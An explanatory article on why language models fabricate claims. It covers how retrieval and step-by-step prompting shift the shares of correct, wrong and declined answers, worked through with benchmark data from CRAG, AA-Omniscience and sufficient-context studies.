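# Accuracy and fabricated claims in retrieval-augmented and step-by-step prompting of language models

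## What are retrieval prompts, step-by-step prompts and fabricated claims?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt. People use these models to answer questions, summarise records and analyse documents, but the models sometimes state things that are untrue or unsupported by their sources. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination; a plainer name is a fabricated claim. Two common ways to get better answers are retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds document search results to the prompt, and chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Neither method checks what the model writes. A model can also decline to answer, so if it declines less often, the shares of correct and fabricated answers can both rise.

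### How a model writes

Developers first pretrain a language model by having it predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) throughout an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers then fine-tune the model, typically using people's ratings of answers, to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. The assistant still answers questions by predicting one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could follow the prompt, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

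No step in that loop looks anything up. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, point out that the same mechanism therefore produces accurate and fabricated content with equal confidence. A model learns spelling because its rules recur in millions of sentences, but a stranger's birthday follows no rule. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets by the pet's birthday. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photographs will teach it the birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different wrong dates, though each had the correct form of a date, which a model can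 learn from patterns.

The same four researchers turned this intuition into a mathematical bound, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give its current form. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones of the sort that fill the training text and half of them plausible errors drawn at random. Someone has to sort the pile. Any language model can do it, by the rule that a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The bound ties the model's errors as a writer to its errors as a sorter:

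$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err with the subscript "sort" is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text, and pretraining reduces it towards zero. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones. In a simplified setting, the bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays.

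The proof assumes error-free training text, so cleaner data would not remove the problem. But it applies to a model that has only been pretrained, and later training can teach the model to output "I don't know".

### From a search to a prompt

Retrieval prompting gives a model facts that its training may have left out. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method and its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*.

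The work begins before anyone asks a question. A program splits the documents into chunks; Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of up to 100 words. A smaller model, the encoder, then turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts about similar things get similar lists. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into an embedding as well, and the search ranks the chunks by how closely their numbers match the question's. The 2020 system measured the match by the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In symbols, chunk $z$ gets this weight for question $x$:

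$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(d(z)^{\top} q(x)\big)$$

where $d(z)$ is the embedding of the chunk and $q(x)$ that of the question. The search keeps the few chunks with the highest weight (five or ten, in the training runs of 2020). A program pastes them into the prompt beside the question, and the model writes its answer by the usual loop.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the variants of each stage. Long chunks bring more context but also more irrelevant text, while short ones are more precise but take more computation. A keyword search can replace the embeddings or run alongside them. Some systems reword the question before the search or re-sort the chunks after it. Pasting the text into the prompt is still the most common way to give it to the model, because it works with any existing model. The original system instead paired the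 question with one chunk at a time and took a weighted combination of the resulting probabilities, and its makers trained the question encoder and the answering model together. People who build retrieval prompts today usually use a finished model and don't train anything.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of AI tools for lawyers, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare adding retrieval to switching from a closed-book exam to an open-book one. Without retrieval, a model asked for the year of a court case has only its training to draw on, and for an obscure case it may give a year that merely sounds right. With retrieval, the prompt includes the case's entry from a legal database.

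The retrieved text makes some continuations far more probable, but the model can still produce others. A basic search for the nearest chunks also always returns something, even when nothing relevant exists. Magesh and colleagues asked one commercial tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it returned a real case by a different judge. They suspect that the search matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther.

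### Writing out the steps

In step-by-step prompting, the model writes out its working before it answers, and the prompt adds no documents. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with worked examples. An ordinary prompt showed the model a few questions with only their answers. If Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, for example, the answer is 11. Wei and colleagues added the working, which was that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Eight such examples were enough for most of their arithmetic tests. Given a new question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, the model wrote out similar working before it gave the answer.

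The examples are optional. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the simpler form now widely used, an instruction such as "Let's think step by step."

Writing out the steps may matter because every token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. Once "23 - 20 = 3" is there, the model only has to add 6 to 3 instead of solving the whole problem at once. A false step also stays in the text, and later steps build on it. Sharpton and colleagues therefore advise users to check the premises of a step-by-step answer as well as its logic. The written steps are not a record of the model's computation. Wei and colleagues say the steps suggest how a model might have reached its answer, but leave open what actually produced it.

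A reasoning model writes at length before answering, even without being told to, because its developers trained it to do so. Kalai and colleagues classify GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as reasoning models. The training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) studies search agents trained this way, using a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

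A step-by-step prompt changes only the model's input, so its effect ends with that conversation, while training changes the model's parameters and so affects the answer to every later question. Worked examples in a prompt also show the model what sound steps look like. A training reward, in its basic form, depends only on the final answer, so an attempt that contains a false step still earns the full reward if the answer is right.

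### One question, three prompts

Arithmetic has answers that anyone can check. Analysis is harder to check, and matching patients to clinical trials is a good example of it, one that Jin, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Large Language Models for Medicine*, use to explain both methods. Take an imaginary patient and a single rule from an imaginary trial. A plain prompt might read:

> Patient record: Woman, 67. Atrial fibrillation. Takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Knee replacement in 2021.
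>
> Trial rule: Exclude anyone on full-dose anticoagulation.
>
> Does the rule exclude this patient? Answer yes or no and give the reason.

The right answer is yes. Apixaban is an anticoagulant, a drug that hinders clotting, and 5 mg twice a day is the usual full dose for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots. The record is in the prompt, but anything the model writes about the drug must come from its training. The model might fabricate a claim by answering, "Yes. Apixaban is an anticoagulant, which works by blocking vitamin K." That is how warfarin, an older drug, works, whereas apixaban blocks a clotting protein called factor Xa.

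A retrieval prompt puts passages from a search in front of the same material:

> Answer from the passages below. If they do not settle the question, say so.
>
> Passage 1, trial protocol: "Full-dose anticoagulation" means any dose prescribed to treat a clot or to prevent stroke in atrial fibrillation. Low doses after surgery do not count.
>
> Passage 2, drug reference: Apixaban is an anticoagulant. The usual dose in atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice daily.
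>
> Patient record: Woman, 67. Atrial fibrillation. Takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Knee replacement in 2021.
>
> Trial rule: Exclude anyone on full-dose anticoagulation.
>
> Does the rule exclude this patient? Answer yes or no and give the reason.

With the definition in the prompt, the model is less likely to make the vitamin K mistake. It might still answer, "Yes. Her dose counts as full-dose anticoagulation, and she may join 14 days after her last tablet (Passage 1)." Passage 1 doesn't contain the 14-day rule, and the full protocol may or may not include it.

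The step-by-step prompt goes back to the bare record:

> Patient record: Woman, 67. Atrial fibrillation. Takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Knee replacement in 2021.
>
> Trial rule: Exclude anyone on full-dose anticoagulation.
>
> Does the rule exclude this patient? Think step by step: list her drugs, say what each is for, compare them with the rule, then answer yes or no.

In a step-by-step answer, a fabricated claim can appear in an intermediate step: "She takes apixaban, an anticoagulant. She started it after a clot in her lung in 2022. Doctors treat lung clots with the full dose. So the answer is yes." The steps follow from one another and the final answer is correct, but the lung clot is fabricated, because there is none in the patient's record.

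Any of these inventions could turn up under any of the prompts.

### What counts as fabricated

The claim about vitamin K is false, while the 14-day rule is unsupported by the supplied text, whether or not it is true. Researchers have called both "hallucinations", and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that the field still has no agreed definition of the term. It first described machine translations unconnected to the source text, then summaries that added things to the source, and only later false statements in general.

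An answer can be true and still contradict the documents supplied in the prompt. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt lists Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998, the correct year. Agreement with the supplied documents is called faithfulness, and a faithful answer would have repeated the mistake. Which answer is better depends on the job. For example, someone who wants a summary of the document needs it to include 2001.

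Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to settle such cases by having the evaluator specify in advance a reference world (the document, say, or the facts at large), which part of it the model has access to, and which source takes priority in a conflict. An answer then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. For example, suppose a model is asked where Sherlock Holmes lives and replies that he is fictional and has no address. That answer is correct if the reference is the real world, but a hallucination if the reference is a passage that puts him in Baker Street. Their scheme also allows a claim to be "unknown". If the two passages are the only reference, the 14-day rule is unknown and so isn't a hallucination. It would be one under the older definition from research on summaries, which counts any unsupported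 addition.

The usual technical labels do not help much because their meaning has drifted. An "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the input. An "extrinsic" hallucination was originally a statement that the source can neither confirm nor refute, but *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for output inconsistent with the model's training data. By that definition, a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host after the 2024 Paris games is out of date but not hallucinating. Its answer would still be wrong on a test that scores answers against the world.

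Magesh and colleagues call an answer misgrounded if it is correct but cites a source that does not support it. Their example is the statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a reference to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They reasonably count this as a hallucination, since the answer includes a false claim about the source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, also ask whether the model relied on the cited passage at all. It may have produced the answer from its training and then attached a passage that happens to fit, which they call post-rationalization. A reader can't detect this by checking the citation, because the passage does support the answer.

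The invented lung clot is another such case, because the verdict is right but the reason is made up. Wei and colleagues found two earlier examples when they read through a model's arithmetic by hand. Both solutions had reached the correct number by coincidence. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) is named after this pattern. A grader who compares only the final answer with the key cannot detect it, and in analysis the final answer is often a yes or no that a random guess would get right half the time. Jin and colleagues suggest that users check the short answers first, then the explanations if the answers are satisfactory. Skipping the second check is riskier in analysis than in a quiz, because readers of an analysis largely want the reasons. A doctor may copy the clot into the patient's notes, and the patient might then be wrongly turned away from another trial that accepts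 people on anticoagulants but excludes anyone who has had a lung clot.

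## How can accuracy and fabrication rise together?

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines the other 50. A new prompt gets it to attempt 30 of the questions it used to decline, and it gets half of them right. The model now has 55 correct answers and 25 wrong ones. Accuracy and the share of fabricated answers have both risen by 15 points, even though none of the original answers changed.

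Every question in such a test ends in one of three ways, so the shares add up to a fixed total:

$$c + w + a = 100\%$$

Here $c$ is the share of questions the model answers correctly (its accuracy), $w$ the share it answers wrongly (its hallucination rate) and $a$ the share it declines to answer (its abstentions). If $a$ falls by 30 points, $c$ and $w$ must rise by a combined 30 points, and the split depends on how accurate the new answers are. A one-point gain in accuracy requires a one-point drop in wrong answers only if abstentions stay the same.

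Treating every wrong answer as a fabrication is a simplification that works for short factual questions, where a wrong answer is a false statement presented as fact. But it misses the invented lung clot in the earlier example, because the verdict there was right. It also does not work for an essay with forty claims, where researchers count the true and false claims separately.

### Four measures of the same answers

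The simplest measure of fabrication is $w$, the share of all questions answered incorrectly. In the example, it rises from 10% to 25%.

Some benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) instead divide the wrong answers by the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

$$\frac{w}{100\% - c} = \frac{w}{w + a}$$

This measures how often the model guesses wrongly when it can't give the right answer. In the example, it rises from 17% (10 of 60) to 56% (25 of 45).

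A reader who never sees the refusals may care more about the share of attempted answers that are correct, $c/(c+w)$, which falls from 80% to 69%.

The last measure is a penalised score, which subtracts something for each wrong answer:

$$S_\lambda = c - \lambda w$$

$\lambda$ (lambda) is the number of right answers needed to offset one wrong answer. With $\lambda = 0$, the score is plain accuracy. With $\lambda = 1$, the model in the example scores 30 both before and after, because half of its new answers were right, which offsets the half that were wrong. With $\lambda = 2$, its score drops from 20 to 5.

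The penalty also determines when a guess is worth making. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, it adds $p - \lambda(1-p)$ to the score on average, and declining adds nothing. So answering pays only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

That means a chance of more than 50% for $\lambda = 1$, 75% for $\lambda = 3$ and 90% for $\lambda = 9$. Someone playing a pub quiz can reasonably set $\lambda$ to zero. A doctor matching patients to trials would want a much higher value, because a false statement about a patient's drugs can do more harm than a true one does good.

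Any of these measures can make a model look better than it is when reported alone. A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero, and one that answers a single easy question and declines the rest can be correct on 100% of its attempts. But readers can calculate the third share and all four measures from any two of the shares, so reporting two is enough.

### GPT-4 Turbo with and without search results

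A benchmark from Meta shows the effect in real models, though newer models have long since replaced them. For the benchmark, *CRAG*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) collected 4,409 questions with known answers about finance, sport, music, film and general topics. Some ask for one simple fact, and others require a comparison or a chain of facts. About one in eight rests on a false premise, such as a question about the rap album that Taylor Swift made before she turned to pop. For each question, the team stored up to 50 pages from a web search, and they estimated that these pages contained the needed facts for 85% of the questions. They also built a database of 2.6 million entities, such as people and companies, that a program could query.

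The basic experiment used 1,335 of the questions. The prompt asked for brief answers and invited the model to write "I don't know" when its confidence was low. For the retrieval runs, a program filled a fixed space in the prompt with web text and database entries. The space was so small that, for over 30% of the questions, the search had found the answer but it did not fit into the prompt. Automated graders then sorted the answers into accurate, incorrect and missing. The missing category included empty responses and requests to clarify the question, as well as abstentions.

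The table gives the published rates for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama 3 70B, without retrieval and with the fullest version of retrieval. The last three rows are calculated from the first three.

| Measure (%) | GPT-4 Turbo, no retrieval | GPT-4 Turbo, retrieval | Llama 3 70B, no retrieval | Llama 3 70B, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ($c$) | 33.5 | 43.6 | 32.3 | 40.6 |
| Wrong ($w$) | 13.5 | 30.1 | 28.9 | 31.6 |
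| Missing ($a$) | 53.0 | 26.3 | 38.8 | 27.8 |
| Wrong, out of all not answered correctly | 20.3 | 53.4 | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Correct, out of attempted | 71.3 | 59.2 | 52.8 | 56.2 |
| Correct minus wrong ($\lambda = 1$) | 20.0 | 13.5 | 3.4 | 9.0 |

Retrieval raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 10.1 points and its hallucination rate by 16.6. Every other measure got worse. Whether the change was worth it depends on $\lambda$. Retrieval gives the higher score if

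$$43.6 - 30.1\lambda > 33.5 - 13.5\lambda$$

which simplifies to $\lambda < 10.1/16.6$, or about 0.61. So the documents helped only a user for whom a wrong answer costs less than about three-fifths of what a right one is worth. Yang and colleagues set the penalty at 1, and by that score retrieval made GPT-4 Turbo worse. The threshold also has a simple reading in terms of guesses. GPT-4 Turbo answered 26.7% more of the questions with retrieval, and the net gain in correct answers was 38% of that. A 38% chance of being right is exactly where a guess breaks even at $\lambda = 0.61$.

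Llama 3 70B had a much better trade-off, gaining 8.3 points of accuracy for 2.7 points of hallucination, so retrieval is worthwhile for it up to a $\lambda$ of about 3.1. That threshold is uncertain because, in a sample of 1,335 questions, chance alone can move a hallucination rate of 30% by about 2.5 points in either direction. Llama's true increase may be close to zero or twice as large as measured. GPT-4 Turbo's increase is far too large to be explained by chance.

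The two models had similar results with retrieval but different ones without it. Without documents, GPT-4 Turbo declined more than half of the questions and was wrong less than half as often as Llama. Retrieval removed most of this tendency to decline (a later section examines why), which was weaker in Llama to begin with. Whether Llama improved with retrieval depends on the measure. The share of its attempted answers that were correct rose from 53% to 56%, but its wrong answers also rose from 43% to 53% of the questions it failed to get right.

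Better retrieval sometimes raised accuracy while lowering fabrication. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo only text from up to five web pages, accuracy rose slightly to 35.9%, but the hallucination rate more than doubled to 28.2%. That change is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.16. Adding the database entries raised accuracy to 41.3% and cut the hallucination rate to 25.1%, which they attribute to the database's brief, precise facts. Widening the web search to 50 pages then raised both rates to the values in the table.

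### What the totals hide

It is tempting to read the CRAG numbers as a story about the questions that GPT-4 Turbo used to decline: some of them became right answers, and more became wrong ones. The totals fit that story, but they fit others as well. Here are two sets of changes that would each produce exactly the published figures:

| Change after retrieval (points) | No correct answer lost | Some correct answers lost |
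|---|---|---|
| Declined → correct | 10.1 | 18.1 |
| Declined → wrong | 16.6 | 8.6 |
| Correct → wrong | 0 | 8.0 |

In the right-hand column, retrieval fills more gaps than the totals suggest, but it also causes errors on about a quarter of the questions the model had been getting right. The two cases need different fixes. If the model is guessing badly on hard questions, it should decline more often, but if the documents are displacing good answers, the system should perhaps skip the search when the model can already answer.

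Results from CRAG show some sign of opposite shifts. Yang and colleagues split part of the questions by how well known their subjects were. With retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo's score (correct minus wrong) rose by 7 points for moderately known subjects and by 6 for obscure ones, but fell by 4 for the most famous. We would need to compare each question's result before and after to know how many answers switched in each direction. The 38% above is therefore a net figure, and the new attempts may have been right more or less often than that.

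### Why counting only correct answers rewards guessing

Many well-known benchmarks rank models by accuracy alone, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ to zero. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this scoring is a large part of why fabrication survives later training. Suppose a model's best candidate answer has a 10% chance of being right. Guessing scores 0.1 on average, while declining scores nothing. The same logic holds at 1%, so a model optimized only for accuracy should never decline, just as a student should fill in every blank when an exam has no deduction for mistakes. Developers use these benchmarks to compare and tune their models, so they end up favouring models that guess.

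Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra hallucination tests will help much while the most widely followed benchmarks still reward guessing. They want those benchmarks to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the instructions. For example, a model might be instructed to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" loses none. This is the break-even rule from above, with $\lambda = 3$.

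The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't explain all fabrication. In CRAG, GPT-4 Turbo gave more than twice as many wrong answers when the prompt included documents, even though its training and the invitation to decline were the same. Scoring incentives may explain why the model was prone to guess at all, but they can't explain the difference between the two prompts.

Deducting points for wrong answers is also a mistake for some tasks. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models and broadly accepts the argument for penalties, makes an exception for work such as coding new features, where attempts that might fail are still useful. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but nothing about a made-up date shows that it is wrong. Stating a different penalty for each benchmark would solve this if people can agree on the penalties.

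Developers may also build models that rarely decline to answer because users prefer them, whatever the leaderboards reward. Yang and colleagues had people grade several commercial products of 2024, and two earned practically the same score. ChatGPT Plus left 1.9% of the questions unanswered and got 25.0% wrong, while a Meta system left 21.8% unanswered and got 16.0% wrong. A company could not determine from the score, or from a changed version of it, which of the two its users would prefer.

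Deducting points for wrong answers is useful only if the model's confidence is a decent guide to whether it is right. If it is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, it can avoid the penalty only by withholding correct answers too.

### AA-Omniscience and the models of autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis built such a deduction into its own benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy and ambiguous ones. The test is closed-book, with instructions to answer only if confident. A grading model then labels each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question on the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25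 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the score lies between -100 and 100. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues admit this weakness but consider it minor in practice, since even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

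The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of incorrect responses among responses that were not fully correct. It is the $w/(100\% - c)$ measure from above, with partially correct answers in the denominator alongside abstentions. We call it the AA rate from here on to avoid confusion with $w$.

Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 private questions for the new version. The table shows results from this version. The share of wrong answers is the AA rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly.

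| Model | Correct (%) | AA rate (%) | Wrong, out of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | probably 68 or more | 59 | probably 19 or less |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | 50 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11 | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4 | about 2 |

The Gemini figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), which also gives Claude Opus 5.5 an AA rate of 50% and a score of 48. Opus 5.5's accuracy $c$ is therefore about 65%, the solution to $c - 0.5(100 - c) = 48$. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports the 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra and ranks its accuracy second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2. The best accuracy before those two models was 68%, by Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. If the ranking still included Fable 5.1, Astra must have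 reached at least about 68%.

Astra's 59% rate is a share of only the questions it did not answer correctly, which were about a third of the total. If that estimate of its accuracy is right, it got at most about one in five of all the questions wrong. Its rate is 9 points above Claude Opus 5.5's, but the two models' shares of wrong answers are probably within a couple of points of each other.

The AA rate can even rise when a model gives no more wrong answers than before. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly, gets 20% wrong and declines 40% has a rate of 33%, because 20 of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly were wrong answers. If it then learns the answers to half of the questions it used to decline, it improves to 60% correct with still 20% wrong, but its rate rises to 20 out of 40, or 50%. A model with a low rate can also give more wrong answers than right ones. At the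 2025 launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates, 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it answered about 22% of questions wrong (26% of the remaining 84%).

Even specialist writers have mixed up the denominators. The DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%. These can't both be shares of the same total because they add up to more than 100%. The right denominator is the 46% of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Taking 88% of that gives wrong answers on about 40% of all questions, and 54 minus 40 is close to the score of 13 that the article also reports.

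The combined score is also limited because its penalty for wrong answers is fixed. On the older question set in September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a score of 42 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 43. Argon had 50% correct and an AA rate of 15%, hence about 7.5% wrong. GPT-6 Astra had 63% correct and a rate of 51%, hence about 19% wrong. The two models are nearly tied at $\lambda = 1$, but at $\lambda = 3$ Argon would score about 28 and GPT-6 Astra about 6. A user who cares only about accuracy would still choose GPT-6 Astra.

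These results show that models can tell, to a fair degree, when to decline. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 10 points more of the questions correctly than Argon did and about 2.5 points more incorrectly, which is a net gain for $\lambda$ up to about 4. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. A model that couldn't separate its good answers from its bad ones would have lost many correct answers in making that reduction. We don't know whether changes in scoring caused the improvement, because developers change many things between models.

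The exact rates should be treated with some caution. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% between the September and October versions of the test, although Artificial Analysis found that most models' overall scores were about the same on both. The test also supplies no documents, so it can't show whether a model that sensibly declines to answer from memory would still do so with a page of search results in its prompt.

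### The grader matters too

People rarely grade thousands of answers by hand, so another model usually marks them correct or wrong. Yang and colleagues averaged the grades from ChatGPT and Llama 3 70B because a model may favour its own answers. Jackson and colleagues tried four graders and kept the one that agreed most closely with human judgement.

Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash ran three automated graders on the same answers in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They asked an open model, Qwen2.5, 80 multi-hop questions. Such questions require several linked facts, as in "What is the capital of the country where Albert Einstein was born?" The model answered each question once from a plain prompt and once with tools that looked up facts in Wikidata, a public database. The graders compared every answer with a reference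 that the team had compiled, mostly from Wikipedia.

| Evaluator | Factual without retrieval (of 80) | Factual with retrieval (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara's hallucination model | 31 | 62 |
| AIMon's hallucination detector | 26 | 48 |
| A language model as judge | 31 | 60 |

Retrieval roughly doubled the number of factual answers according to all three evaluators. But for the same text, Vectara classed 22.5% of the answers with retrieval as fabricated, while AIMon classed 40% that way. Alsayyed and colleagues explain that AIMon's detector penalises an unsupported phrase even when the answer is largely correct. Two studies with different evaluators could therefore report a gap of 17.5 points between systems that perform equally well. Comparing two prompts with the same grader is much safer, though the result can still be skewed if the grader scores the style of one of them lower.

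The cut-off for labelling an answer hallucinated also matters. Vectara's model scores each answer from 0 to 1. By raw score, the retrieval answer beat the plain one on 53 questions and lost on 24. When the team converted the scores into two labels, retrieval changed 34 answers from hallucinated to factual and 3 from factual to hallucinated, and the rest kept the same label. CRAG's totals don't show how many answers switched in each direction.

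A fourth evaluator checked whether answers were faithful to the retrieved material and passed 54 of the 79 it assessed. Of the 25 that failed, 5 had passed all three other evaluators, so an answer could match the reference without support from what the tools had returned. The reference also caused errors. For instance, when a company had several founders, a correct answer could count as a hallucination because it named a different founder from the reference.

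Alsayyed and colleagues call their results exploratory because they used only 80 questions. Neither of their two labels covers refusals, so we cannot tell from the counts how much of the improvement came from questions that the plain model would have declined to answer.

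## When does retrieved text reduce invention, and when does it add to it?

Retrieval more than doubled GPT-4 Turbo's wrong answers in the CRAG test but roughly doubled the number of factual answers in the Wikidata test. Both systems put retrieved facts in the prompt, so the use of retrieval can't explain the difference. Whether the retrieved text contains an answer matters more, as does what the model does when the text has none. The prompt can affect that behavior by telling the model to decline, fall back on its own knowledge or simply answer.

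### Relevant text and sufficient text

A search can return a page on exactly the right topic that still doesn't answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, therefore sort retrieved text by a stricter test than relevance. For a question $Q$ and retrieved text $C$, the context is sufficient if

$$\text{there is an } A' \text{ that is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given } C$$

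In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, two of the same researchers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), illustrate this with a question about the web's "Page Not Found" error, or error 404: which famous laboratory housed the Room 404 that gave the error its name? A passage that explains the error and lists causes, such as a mistyped address, is relevant but insufficient, while one that places Room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient.

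The CERN passage is also false. Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web at CERN, told *Wired* in 2017 that the story is a myth. The passage still counts as sufficient because it gives a plausible answer to a question about a laboratory, which is all the definition requires. Joren and colleagues chose this definition deliberately so that a program can check new questions without an answer key. But a model can therefore follow sufficient text faithfully and still give a wrong answer.

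Sufficient text may still require the model to combine facts. For example, a passage can establish that Bob was born in New York by saying that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born there, but not by saying only that his mother was born there. Ambiguity can also make text insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille does.

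Joren and colleagues used a model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to sort about 1,450 questions. They gave it one worked example and told it to write out and answer a list of sub-questions before its verdict. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples, compared with 81% for a simpler check of whether the known answer appears anywhere in the text. The model's labels are accurate enough to compare large groups of questions, but each group will include some questions that belong in the other.

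### Abstention with and without documents

The 1,450 questions came from three sets. FreshQA has questions whose answers change over time, each with web pages that people picked by hand. Musique's questions require linking two to four facts, and HotPotQA's draw on Wikipedia. The rater found sufficient text for 77% of the FreshQA questions but about 45% of those in the other two sets. Another automated grader then marked each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention.

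The models declined to answer less often when the prompt included documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's hardly changed, going from 34.4% to 31.2%.

The three models can't be reliably ranked from these numbers. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where a model without documents has a good reason to decline, because it can't know what has changed since its training. Joren and colleagues do not name the question set behind the other figures. Claude's 52% is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy they report. On FreshQA, Claude with retrieval correctly answered 73.1% of the questions with sufficient text and 33.3% of the rest. That is 64% overall, so it could have abstained on at most 36%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 45% on Musique and 49% on HotPotQA. Perhaps the 52% counts only questions with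 insufficient text, in which case the drop in abstentions across all questions was larger than the published one.

Joren and colleagues suggest that abstention fell because the presence of any text, useful or not, may make a model more confident. This is a conjecture, since they measured how often the models declined but did not test whether adding text raised the models' confidence. Some of the drop is expected, because a model that has been given the answer should stop declining. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. The retrieval prompt for the large models asked for an accurate and concise answer from the search results and did not mention declining.

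A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids that last problem. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered 500 questions from each of two sets, with and without documents. Both prompts included an instruction to write "I don't know" if uncertain. Each cell shows the rate without documents, then the rate with them.

| Model and questions | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) |
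|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Musique | 2.8 → 19.6 | 76.4 → 53.6 | 20.8 → 26.8 |
| Llama, HotPotQA | 18.8 → 36.8 | 57.0 → 40.4 | 24.2 → 22.8 |
| Mistral, Musique | 6.6 → 28.8 | 29.8 → 11.8 | 63.6 → 59.4 |
| Mistral, HotPotQA | 32.0 → 46.6 | 7.6 → 9.2 | 60.4 → 44.2 |

Abstention fell in three of the four cases, but wrong answers increased in only one, Llama on Musique. That case looks like a milder version of GPT-4 Turbo on CRAG. A cautious model received text that was insufficient more than half the time, and it answered many questions that it would otherwise have declined. Mistral rarely declined even without retrieved text, and it gave many wrong answers that the documents could correct.

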